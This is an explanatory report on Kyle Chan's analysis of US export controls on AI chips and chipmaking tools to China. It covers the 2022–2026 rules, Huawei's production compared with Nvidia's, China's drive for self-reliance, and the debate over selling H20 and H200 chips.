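# Kyle Chan on US export controls for AI chips

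## Who is Kyle Chan, and what do US chip export controls restrict?

Kyle Chan is a researcher at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, who studies Chinese industrial policy and technology. Much of Chan's recent work concerns US export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods or technology abroad, or ban their export outright. The controls discussed here cover both AI chips, which are processors built to train and run AI models, and the machines that make these chips. The US government issued the first broad set of these rules against China in October 2022 and has revised them several times since.

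### Career and writings

Chan grew up in Los Angeles and holds degrees from the University of Chicago, the London School of Economics and Princeton. After earning a doctorate at Princeton, Chan took a postdoctoral post in its sociology department. The Brookings staff page *Kyle Chan* also lists a past role as adjunct researcher at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. Chan still held the Princeton post in February 2025 and had become a fellow of Brookings' John L. Thornton China Center by April 2026. Chan also writes High Capacity, a newsletter on Chinese technology, and hosts a podcast of the same name.

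Chan has written as much about electric cars, batteries, robots and high-speed trains as about chips, and approaches export controls by studying Chinese ministries and factories. The programme of the February 2025 hearing reflects this focus. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Made in China 2025* (2025) lists Chan on a panel about Beijing's approach to innovation, after a separate panel on technology competition between the two countries.

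These are the texts by Chan that are most relevant to chip controls. The dates of the newsletter posts come from Personal Learnings' *High Capacity*, a third-party archive of the emails.

- *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, 6 February 2025: a survey of Chinese industrial policy, with a short passage on chips.
- "Chinese semiconductors and alternative paths to innovation", 19 March 2025: a post that introduces a translated essay by He Pengyu, which also appeared as Sinification's *Why China Is Winning the Chip War*.
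- "Double-edged swords in the US-China Cold War", 25 April 2025: a post on economic weapons that hurt both sides.
- *Huawei the Hydra*, 2 May 2025: a post on the company that leads China's drive for its own chips.
- "Full Stack", 27 June 2025: a RAND report with four co-authors on Chinese policy for AI, which Chan announced in the newsletter that day.
- *Leashing Chinese AI Needs Smart Chip Controls*, autumn 2025: an article with Ray Wang in the magazine Foreign Policy.
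- "Does China care about AGI?", 15 February 2026: a post on whether Beijing is racing to build human-level AI.
- *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 16 April 2026: a statement to the House Select Committee on China, with the fullest account of Chan's views on the controls.

### What an AI chip does

Modern AI models consist of billions of numbers, and running one means repeatedly multiplying large tables of those numbers. An ordinary processor does a few of the calculations at a time. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of processor that made Nvidia the leading supplier of AI chips, does thousands at once.

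Developers need these chips both to train AI models and to run them. In training, they feed a model vast amounts of text or other data and adjust its numbers slightly after each batch. The total computing power available for training and running models is called compute. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, puts the number of GPUs used to train GPT-4 at about 25,000 and cites expert estimates that a single leading model could require millions of chips by 2030.

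Running a finished model takes far less computing per answer than training, but the computing continues for as long as people use the model. A company short of chips has to serve fewer users or serve them more slowly. Compute at this stage also affects the quality of answers, because newer models work through long chains of reasoning before they reply. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argues for this reason that chips suited to running models should be restricted as well as those suited to training. Its example is Nvidia's H20, which the company weakened to meet US rules for China. The H200, also part of the debate, is a stronger chip of the same generation.

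An AI chip has to do arithmetic quickly and receive data fast enough to stay busy. It gets that data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers and placed close to the processor. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* puts modern HBM at 3.35 terabytes a second, more than 130 times the 25 gigabytes a second of traditional memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supplied nearly all of the world's HBM in 2023, and Chinese firms struggle to make it in volume. Large training runs also need fast links between chips, because thousands of them must keep exchanging partial results.

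Programmers have written most AI code on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and moving that code to another company's chips takes time and money. Huawei, whose Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative, therefore has to close a gap in software as well as hardware.

### How a licence requirement works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Its Commerce Control List describes goods by their technical features, and its Entity List names foreign companies and other bodies that BIS regards as a risk to US security or foreign policy. An exporter checks the product against the first list and the customer against the second. If either list requires a licence for the sale, the exporter must get one from BIS before shipping.

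A licence requirement can amount to a ban or to little more than paperwork, depending on how BIS judges applications. BIS refuses nearly all applications under a presumption of denial, but checks each one against set conditions under case-by-case review. The government can therefore change what China may buy without changing the list of controlled goods.

It did so on 13 January 2026, according to Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues' *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), with a new policy on reviewing applications to sell certain chips. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) sets out some of the conditions. An exporter's shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity it has shipped to customers in the United States for use there. BIS allows exporters to measure that quantity in units or total computing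 performance. The exporter must also make sure that no chip goes to a military, intelligence or weapons-related use.

US export controls can apply to chips made outside the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of them. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over goods made abroad if the maker used US technology, software or equipment. BIS widened this rule in 2020 to cover any firm that used such equipment to produce chips for Huawei, and Huawei lost access to TSMC's factories.

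The system has a gap because a licence governs the movement of goods, and a Chinese company that rents time on chips in another country's data centre imports nothing. The 2022 and 2023 rules largely did not cover this practice, known as remote access. The Biden administration tried to restrict it in January 2025, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule within months.

### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

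Before 2022, the US government had mostly controlled chip exports to China company by company, with Huawei as the chief target. The rule that BIS issued on 7 October 2022 applied to all of China and restricted both finished AI chips and the means of making them.

BIS required a licence for a finished chip if it had a performance score of 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score was the number of operations the chip could perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. It narrowly met both conditions, so it needed a licence.

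The controls also restrict the means of making chips, including the software for laying out circuits, the tools that print, etch and deposit a chip's layers, and the parts Chinese firms might use to build such tools themselves. BIS aimed the rules on tools at factories able to make processors of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or better (a smaller number means a more advanced chip). As the policy journal American Affairs notes, the new controls covered "U.S. persons" too, so American engineers needed permission to help advanced Chinese factories even when no American product changed hands.

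China was already unable to buy the most important tool, the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and the first Trump administration had worked to stop their sale to China. Chinese factories were left with older deep ultraviolet machines, which can still produce advanced chips if the factory prints each layer in several passes, but this leads to more defects and higher costs.

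Officials justified the controls on security grounds. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes four aims: to keep the US lead in advanced chips and AI; to slow China's development of rival capabilities, including in defence and intelligence; to counter the Chinese policy of turning commercial technology to military use; and to slow China's effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry.

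Nvidia soon designed chips that complied with the limits. It kept the A100's computing speed, cut the speed of the links between chips to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the result in China as the A800. It made a similar version of its next chip, the H100, called the H800, which the Chinese company DeepSeek later used for its language models. BIS had picked the wrong feature to measure, since buyers could make up for slower links by engineering around them or using more chips.

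On 17 October 2023, BIS dropped the condition on link speed, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip. It also added a measure of performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, to restrict smaller chips with scores as low as 1,600. This was meant to keep buyers from assembling the same power from many small, efficient chips. The A800 and H800 now needed licences, and BIS extended the restrictions to 43 more countries to stop goods from reaching China through third parties. BIS also tightened the rules on chipmaking tools, and the Netherlands agreed to limit sales of ASML's best deep ultraviolet machines.

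Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned Nvidia against designing another chip to fit just under the export-control threshold: "I'm going to control it the very next day." But the government did not require a licence for the H20, which Nvidia announced in November 2023, until the spring of 2025.

The US began restricting exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, the main targets were Chinese designers of AI chips (especially Huawei) and SMIC, the foundry (a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs) best able to produce them. HBM is a finished product, but it belongs here with the means of production because Huawei's Ascend chips cannot work without it.

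### The dilemma

When the US blocks sales of Nvidia chips, Chinese AI companies have less compute that year, whereas blocking sales of chipmaking tools limits how many chips Huawei can get made in later years. Chan often writes about how the chip restrictions also give Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise lack. An AI company that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei instead. Its orders help pay for the next Ascend design, and its engineers, who would otherwise have stayed with CUDA, start fixing the faults in Huawei's software.

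The idea comes from Chan's work on other industries, including industrial robots and cars. In the February 2025 testimony, Chan described a "domestic substitution effect", in which Chinese products gradually replace foreign ones inside China. Chinese firms gain sales, and their foreign rivals lose one of their largest markets. Buyers often resist switching. Chinese carmakers, for example, still bought more than 90 per cent of their chips from foreign suppliers, although a government ministry was pressing them to buy domestic ones. An export ban helps the ministry by cutting off foreign suppliers that buyers would otherwise keep using.

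Chan has grown firmer in the view that export controls could speed up China's technological progress. In May 2025, Chan asked whether trying to cut China off had sped up its technology instead. By April 2026, Chan was telling the House committee that the controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term but "may ultimately accelerate" Chinese chipmaking over the medium and long term. That statement covers chipmaking tools as well as chips, since a Chinese factory that cannot buy foreign equipment will buy from Chinese toolmakers. As a remedy, Chan and Wang proposed calibrated controls in autumn 2025, meaning limits set to hold back Chinese AI without driving Chinese buyers to domestic chips.

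If Chan is right, the controls undermine one of their own purposes, which is to slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. The main reason to doubt this is that Beijing adopted a national plan for a world-leading chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first broad rule. The Congressional Research Service also points out that Chinese policy already restricts foreign firms' access to the market as domestic firms catch up. On this view, Huawei would have received the government's backing, and eventually the customers, whatever Washington did. Chan acknowledges the 2014 plan but argues that the US measures moved the effort "into high gear". How serious the dilemma is depends on how much more China has done since 2022 than it would have done anyway.

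## Have the controls slowed China's AI and chipmaking?

Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI for now but are unlikely to stop it. "Export controls are not a panacea, but they have bought us some time," Chan told the House Select Committee on China on 16 April 2026, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models*. Chan (2026) called the controls "only partial solutions" in written testimony for the same hearing and devoted about one page in eleven to them.

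### The reasoning in the April 2026 testimony

Chinese policymakers support the whole chain from chips and data centres to models and applications. Chan says their goal is to use AI in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, and that they are less interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. This matters for the controls because a shortage of compute does most harm to a country trying to build the largest models. If the contest were only about compute and AGI, Chan wrote, the United States would have the decisive advantage. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk of reaching AGI, so the controls may hurt them more than they hurt Beijing's plans.

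Chinese developers have responded to the shortage by building models that need less computing power to train and run. Many use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. They also store the model's numbers less precisely, which saves memory and computing power but can reduce quality. American companies use these methods too, but Chan argues that Chinese ones depend on them more, largely out of necessity. Some Chinese developers have also trained their models on the answers of stronger American ones, a practice called distillation. Chan wants it stopped but doubts that it explains most of China's progress, because Chinese researchers publish original work that their American peers recognise.

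In April 2026 Chan put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind the best American ones. That lag is a poor measure of the controls' effect, because Chinese developers also have less money than their American rivals and might have trailed without any controls. Efficiency gains, smuggled chips and rented computing abroad have also helped them keep up. Chan gives no figure for how long the controls have delayed Chinese developers.

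Chan does say what the United States should do with it, and names three gaps to fill:

- **Energy.** China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while American data centres face a growing shortage of power. Chan wants faster permits and grid connections, and more transformers and other electrical equipment.
- **Open models.** Chinese companies release many of their best models for anyone to download and adapt, which has helped them spread abroad. Chan suggests that Washington offer American companies financial or other incentives to do the same.
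- **Research computing.** University researchers cannot afford the compute that companies have. Chan proposes a national programme to supply it.

Chan also wants the two governments to consider common safety protocols for AI. Chan thinks most of the American effort should go into these tasks rather than further controls.

### How short of compute is China?

Some of the best evidence comes from Chinese companies. Chan and Wang reported in autumn 2025 that Tencent and Baidu, two of the country's largest internet companies, had described compute as a major bottleneck. Both have shareholders to reassure, which makes the admission more credible. Chris McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, that DeepSeek has repeatedly called compute its biggest constraint, including in a technical paper that month.

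Alibaba also plans to spend much less on AI than the largest American tech companies. It plans to invest over $53 billion across three years, Chan told the committee, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

It is harder to say how much of this gap the controls explain. Chan lists limited capital as a separate constraint, especially for start-ups. McGuire thinks the big Chinese cloud companies spend little mainly because they cannot get enough chips to fill new data centres. Both could be right, since a start-up may lack money while Alibaba lacks chips, but if Chan's account is better, the controls explain less of the gap.

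Chinese policy has wasted some of the country's compute. In *Full Stack*, a RAND paper from June 2025, Chan, Smith and colleagues criticised the inefficient allocation of AI chips among companies. Chan's newsletter summary of the paper, *China's AI industrial policy* (2025), adds that poorly built facilities have hampered a national programme to build computing centres in the western provinces. The paper still counts the controls on chips and chipmaking tools among the bottlenecks that even massive state support will struggle to overcome.

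### What limits Chinese chip production

SMIC has to print advanced chips in several passes on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which lowers its yield (the share of chips on a silicon wafer that work). The problem is worse for AI chips than for phone chips, because AI chips are larger and so more likely to contain a flaw.

In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, the research firm SemiAnalysis attributes SMIC's poor yields to an immature manufacturing process, the export controls, and the difficulty of making a die (the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits) as large as the Ascend's. SMIC therefore uses only a small part of its capacity for Ascend dies.

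The tool controls have limited SMIC's technology more than its output. SMIC remains at about the 7-nanometre generation, which Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020, but it can keep adding production lines at that level. Current rules bar only the most advanced of the DUV machines used for this work, according to a report summarised by TrendForce, a market research firm. In *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) estimated that China had several hundred DUV machines and expected them to be able to print millions of high-end dies in 2026. SMIC and other Chinese foundries aim to raise their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years, according to a Nikkei report that Chan cites.

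Chinese toolmakers are also trying to replace foreign machines. SMIC has begun testing a deep ultraviolet lithography machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company linked to Huawei. The machine was designed for 28-nanometre chips, but TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, reports that SMIC is using repeated passes to make 7-nanometre ones. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, though Chan expects commercial use to be years away.

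The December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) created a second limit on production, because a working die needs memory beside it to become a finished AI chip. According to McGuire, SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could have as many as 1.5 million dies made in 2025 but would complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked enough HBM. If those figures are right, extra lithography machines would have added few finished chips that year. In his April 2026 testimony, Chan named advanced fabrication as China's main near-term bottleneck and did not discuss HBM supply.

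### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

McGuire multiplies the number of chips each company makes by the performance of each chip. The performance figures come from the product plans that Nvidia and Huawei published in 2025. The number of Huawei chips is much less certain, so McGuire uses two cases. The median case starts from the top of the public estimates for 2025, and the high case doubles it.

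| Year | Huawei chips, median case | Huawei chips, high case | Nvidia chips | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 5% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | 10.1 million | 2% |

The often-quoted fall from 5 per cent to 2 per cent therefore rests on assumptions that favour Huawei. In the median case, its share starts below 3 per cent and falls to 1 per cent by 2027. Huawei's production grows faster than Nvidia's, but its share still falls because Nvidia's best chip goes from about five times as powerful as Huawei's to seventeen times. Huawei's new chips for 2026, the Ascend 950 series, have less processing power than their predecessor, the Ascend 910C.

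Figures from 2026 broadly support the estimate. According to Chan's testimony, Huawei expected to make 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips that year. That is halfway between McGuire's median case of 500,000 950-series chips and the high case of 1 million. If Huawei's output of the older 910C was also about halfway between the two cases, its total would be near 3 per cent of Nvidia's.

A rough check using a different method gives a similar answer. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* estimates that one Nvidia B300 can do the work of three to five Ascend chips when running a model. At that rate, 750,000 Ascends equal 150,000 to 250,000 B300s, or 2 to 4 per cent of the chips McGuire expected Nvidia to make in 2026.

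Chinese companies other than Huawei also supply AI chips. Cambricon, for example, planned to deliver 500,000 in 2026. Even if each Cambricon chip matched a Huawei Ascend, the 1.25 million chips the two companies planned in total would be well short of McGuire's high case for Huawei alone. Huawei could reach the high case with the millions of dies that Fedasiuk and Torres forecast, but only if it found enough memory to go with them.

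There are two reasons for caution. McGuire notes that TSMC illicitly made nearly 3 million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, so chips completed in 2025 may reveal little about what SMIC can do. American Affairs points out that the industry has also become harder to observe, because important companies are unlisted and much of the news comes from selective leaks.

The estimate also leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies already own, rent abroad or smuggle in. It measures how much computing power Huawei can add each year, which makes it a good test of the controls on chipmaking tools but an incomplete guide to how much computing power Chinese AI developers have.

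Huawei looks much stronger when measured by its share of the Chinese market. Chan told the committee, citing the research firm IDC, that Chinese suppliers had 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025 and that Huawei made about half of those sales. Nvidia had held 90 per cent or more before 2023. Huawei can have a fifth of the Chinese market and still produce less than a twentieth of Nvidia's computing power, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and US rules limit what it can sell in China.

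### Working around the missing tools

In early 2025, at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Made in China 2025* (2025), Chan said the Chinese government tries several strategies at once and changes course when one fails. Its workarounds for chips included new uses of DUV machines and advanced packaging, which joins several dies closely together so that they work as one chip. Chan said AI companies were also adapting gaming chips, and Huawei was using DeepSeek's advances to get more performance from its own chips.

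In March 2025 Chan expanded on this in an introduction to an essay by the Peking University researcher He Pengyu, *Why China Is Winning the Chip War Against the U.S.* It also covers RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor follows, and chiplets, small dies combined into a larger chip. Chiplets help SMIC's yields because a flaw ruins a smaller piece of silicon. RISC-V reduces dependence on foreign chip designs but doesn't help a factory that is short of chipmaking tools.

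He's essay is mainly about older kinds of chips, which are used in cars, appliances and machinery and which the US controls mostly don't cover. He argues that mass-producing them builds skills that later carry over to advanced chips. In the 1970s, for example, Japanese companies working on cheap calculator chips learned methods that they later used to overtake American memory makers. Chan found the argument insightful and concluded that a country can catch up by innovating in a new direction instead of following the leader's path.

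Barry Naughton, an economist who testified alongside Chan in February 2025, gave reasons to doubt that it will work for advanced chips. China has done best in industries such as batteries and solar panels, where many small companies can enter and compete. A leading chip factory needs a vast range of equipment working together from the start, along with skills that people learn only on the job. Naughton said China had repeatedly failed to create large national champions in this industry.

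By April 2026 Chan was paying more attention to Huawei's large systems. The CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend chips to make up for each chip's weakness, although it uses more power than comparable American systems. Linking so many chips helps a company that needs one powerful machine, but it uses up scarce chips quickly. McGuire calculates that even in the high case Huawei could make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, compared with almost 300,000 of Nvidia's comparable 72-chip systems.

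Workarounds also take engineers and money away from other tasks. Chinese companies have to choose between improving their models now and protecting themselves against future sanctions, according to Chan and colleagues, who still expected China to remain at least a close second to the United States.

### What Chan recommends on chipmaking tools

Chan wants to help American toolmakers as well as restrict what China can obtain. In the February 2025 testimony, Chan urged Washington to support industries where American companies still lead, including chip manufacturing and advanced industrial equipment, because keeping an industry is much easier than rebuilding it. When a member of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked which sectors Congress should watch, Chan picked manufacturing equipment and said the government should find out which American producers were in financial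 trouble or under pressure from China.

In the same testimony, Chan called for limits on American high-tech companies opening factories or research centres in China. Chan would not let them trade away even outdated technology. This position follows from Chan's research on trains and cars, where foreign companies earned good profits in China for some years while training the competitors that later displaced them.

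In April 2026 Chan supported existing efforts to keep advanced tools, such as extreme ultraviolet machines, from China, and said the United States should continue to use export controls. But neither testimony addresses whether Washington should restrict more of the older DUV machines, which is now one of the main disputes over tools. Fedasiuk and Torres want urgent limits on China's ability to buy and upgrade these machines. The White House promised tighter tool controls in its July 2025 AI plan, but David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, testified in June 2026 that it had not yet delivered them.

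### Did the controls cause China's drive for self-reliance?

Chan traces China's current drive for self-sufficiency in chips to the first Trump administration's measures on Huawei and extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and to the Biden administration's rules of 2022 and 2023. In testimony in April 2026, Chan argues that these shocks made self-sufficiency a priority across the whole supply chain, not only in chip production.

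Critics of this view point to Beijing's earlier efforts. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* traces the goal of self-sufficiency in chips to a 2006 national plan. It also notes that the toolmaker AMEC received state investment in 2015, and that another, Naura, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the Biden rules. The Naura example is weaker evidence because the support came after Chan's first shock. But the 2006 plan and the AMEC investment do show that Beijing wanted its own toolmakers before the United States gave it an urgent reason.

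A CSIS study of Huawei finds that self-sufficiency in chips had been an aim of China's industrial policy but became a matter of national security after 2018, when Washington acted against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE and then Huawei. Naughton similarly testified at the February 2025 hearing that the first round of the trade war "shocked" and "scared" Chinese leaders, and that self-reliance became explicit policy in 2020.

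The controls also changed the behaviour of Chinese customers. For decades the government had pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results because foreign ones were usually better. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the fear of losing foreign supplies has brought customers' demand into line with what Chinese suppliers plan to make, which government pressure could not do. This is the best support for Chan's position, since Beijing's subsidies had also failed to do this by themselves.

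However, more effort does not always produce better chips. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that a network of more than 2,000 companies was working towards over 70 per cent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. But Huawei's plans for 2026 included chips with less processing power than its current best. There is good evidence that the controls have increased China's spending and commitment, but Chan's further claim, that they may speed up Chinese chipmaking over the medium and long term, is still a forecast.

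Even if Chan is right about the past, loosening the controls might not reverse the effect. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that Beijing now expects Washington to cut off supplies at any time and will keep subsidising its chip industry regardless. On this view, strict controls add little to China's drive for self-reliance but still hold back its AI. The argument is persuasive about subsidies but less so about customers, who have less reason to order from Huawei if they can buy Nvidia chips.

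## Should the US sell Nvidia chips such as the H20 to China?

Chan's answer is a qualified yes. In an autumn 2025 article in Foreign Policy, he and Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher, argued for calibrated controls that would keep the best American chips out of China but allow sales of chips good enough that Chinese companies have little reason to switch to Huawei.

### The argument in Foreign Policy

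The case has five steps:

1. Chinese AI companies lack compute. Chan and Wang put the American advantage in computing capacity at ten to one, and thought it might widen as Nvidia and AMD improved their chips.
2. These companies would rather buy from Nvidia than from Huawei. They had stockpiled an estimated $16 billion of H20s and turned to the grey market for more chips.
3. Strict controls could force them to switch. Some large Chinese companies had begun to experiment with Huawei's systems, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had acknowledged a fall in its Chinese market share from 95 to 50 per cent.
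4. Their custom would improve Huawei's products. Working together, they could build a self-sufficient system of chips and software, and American chipmakers would pass a "point of no return" in the Chinese market.
5. Washington should therefore set its limits to preserve the American lead without pushing Chinese companies into relying on domestic chips.

The first two steps describe what had already happened, while the third and fourth are partly forecasts. Much of the supposed $16 billion stockpile may have been undelivered orders, since the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, which argues for a ban, gives the same sum for more than 1.3 million H20s that Nvidia had yet to export.

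Neither the abstract of Chan and Wang's article nor Chan's later testimony sets a performance threshold for the fifth step. In April 2026 Chan supported controls on "cutting-edge American semiconductors" and said such measures work best when they are selective, which still leaves a wide range of possible limits. Any limit would also have to change over time, since a chip that outperforms Huawei's best one year may not do so two years later.

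### Why Chinese companies prefer Nvidia

After Washington said in July 2025 that it would allow H20 sales again, Wang said that China's largest internet companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, would still prefer Nvidia's products, "whether it's H20 or whatever comes next". Asia News Network's *China can buy Nvidia H20 chips again*, which quoted Wang, also cited a Reuters report that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 more chipsets from its manufacturer to meet demand.

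Part of the H20's appeal is its performance, especially its memory. A chip has to read much of the model from memory to produce each word of an answer, so memory speed, or bandwidth, often limits how fast it can reply. The 2023 rules restricted processing power and density but not memory bandwidth. The researcher Lennart Heim explained on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* that Nvidia gave the H20 the best memory available and kept its processing power just below the limit. SemiAnalysis calculated that the H20 would run language models over 20 per cent faster than the H100, the more powerful chip Nvidia had derived it from.

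Reliability matters most in training. Thousands of chips work in step for weeks, and a fault in one chip or link can stall the whole run. Engineers who have trained models on Nvidia hardware know how it tends to fail and how to recover, but they would have to relearn this on Ascend.

Leaving CUDA also takes more than buying new chips. Engineers must rewrite routines they tuned for Nvidia's processors, check that the new chips give the same results, and recover the lost speed while their competitors release new models.

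Huawei also competes with its potential customers Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in cloud computing and AI services, so they would prefer not to depend on it for chips, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). Some of them are designing their own. This complicates Chan and Wang's third step, because a company that loses access to Nvidia chips does not have to put all its effort into helping Huawei, though it would still be leaving American technology.

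But the software obstacle is shrinking. In the April 2026 testimony, Chan said that Huawei had made its Ascend 950PR more compatible with CUDA, which makes switching easier. DeepSeek has optimised its V4 model for Ascend chips. If such work continues, Nvidia will need a larger hardware advantage to keep its Chinese customers.

### Three chips compared

The following example, which is not Chan's, compares Nvidia's H20 and H200 with the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025. It then converts one large sale of each Nvidia chip into an equivalent number of 910Cs. The H20 sale is the 1.3 million chips on order in 2025. The H200 sale is 1 million chips, slightly more than the January 2026 rule would allow, according to an estimate in the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

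| | H20 | H200 | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing power (trillion 16-bit operations a second) | 148 | 989 | about 780 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Size of the sale | 1.3 million | 1 million | – |
| Processing power of the sale, in 910Cs | 250,000 | 1.3 million | – |
| Memory bandwidth of the sale, in 910Cs | 1.6 million | 1.5 million | – |

The processing figure for the 910C comes from SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, which lists 300,000 trillion operations a second for the 384-chip system. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the H200 ahead of the 910C by 50 per cent in bandwidth and by 32 per cent in processing power, compared with 27 per cent in the table.

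Training a model depends mostly on processing power. A company would need about five H20s to match one Huawei 910C, so H20 sales would take little training work from Huawei. Running models depends more on bandwidth. The H20 has a quarter more bandwidth than the 910C and would compete with it directly for this work. The H200 has more processing power and bandwidth than the 910C, so it could displace Huawei in either training or running models.

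The H200 sale would add about five times as much processing power as the H20 sale, but slightly less bandwidth. A government worried mainly about Chinese companies training larger models should be much more concerned about the H200s. If it is worried about how many users those companies can serve, the two sales are about equally concerning.

Neither sale would necessarily reduce Huawei's revenue. Given its production problems, Huawei can plausibly sell every chip it makes, in which case imports would only add to China's total compute. But imports could still change who buys from Huawei. Alibaba might train on H200s and leave Huawei's Ascend chips to state-owned companies whose engineers do less to improve the software. Chan and Wang's fourth step depends on who Huawei's customers are as well as on its income.

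### The H20: restricted, released and refused

Nvidia earned $12 billion to $15 billion from Chinese sales of the H20 in 2024, according to Brookings, and demand rose again in early 2025 as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent sought chips to run DeepSeek's models. On 9 April the US government began requiring a licence for these sales. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the change and could not ship another $2.5 billion, Asia Times reported. Nvidia first estimated its write-off at $5.5 billion, but recorded a charge of $4.5 billion in its results for the quarter.

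About two weeks later, on 25 April, Chan wrote in *Double-edged swords in the US-China Cold War* that both countries were looking for any leverage short of military action. He argued that there is "no such thing as escalation dominance", meaning that neither government can keep raising the stakes and count on the other to suffer more. The post covers the whole economic conflict, but its argument applies well to the H20 restriction, which denied Chinese companies chips and cost Nvidia billions. China also had leverage through rare earth metals, which electronics makers need. The two governments cut their tariffs on 12 May, and Chan said in The Wire China's *Kyle Chan on What We Need to Know About China's Industrial Policy* (2025) that the speed of the reset was a surprise.

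In July 2025 the Commerce Department said it would license H20 sales after all. The following month Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales in China. Analysts told Fortune (2025) that the deal was a one-off product of the trade talks, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already asking "why not expand it?" The payment had little to do with calibration, since it limited neither the quality nor the quantity of the chips and gave the government a financial interest in higher sales.

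By then Chinese officials had begun to discourage purchases. About two weeks after Washington lifted its block on the H20, regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor safety risks" in the chip, Fortune (2025) reported on 1 August. Nvidia denied that there was any hidden way to control its chips. The authorities told Chinese companies not to buy the H20, and Brookings says that Nvidia sold none after the July reversal and stopped making it. FDD's *Signaling Confidence in Its Domestic Industry, China Bans Foreign AI Chips* (2025) reports that on 5 November Beijing ordered state-funded data centres to stop buying or using foreign AI chips.

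### The H200: approved but undelivered

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*. Ahmed, in *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*, relayed a report that Huawei's new Ascend chips had prompted the decision. Brookings describes the aim as making Chinese companies dependent on less powerful Nvidia chips so they would not develop their own.

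That reasoning resembles Chan and Wang's but covers only half of their proposal. They also wanted to protect the American lead in compute, and the H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power.

The rule of 13 January 2026 limits volume to half of what the exporter ships to American customers. It also routes the chips through a testing laboratory so that the United States can collect a 25 per cent tariff. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the estimated allowance of just under 1 million H200s is more than twice as many comparable chips as Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. The cap rises with Nvidia's American sales of the chip and does not depend on how much compute China has or how good Huawei's chips are, the two things that Chan and Wang would need to balance.

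American officials reviewing a licence also had to consider whether Chinese orders would take chips from US customers, according to the Institute for Progress. Huang said in mid-March 2026 that Nvidia would restart H200 production for China after securing approvals from Chinese regulators.

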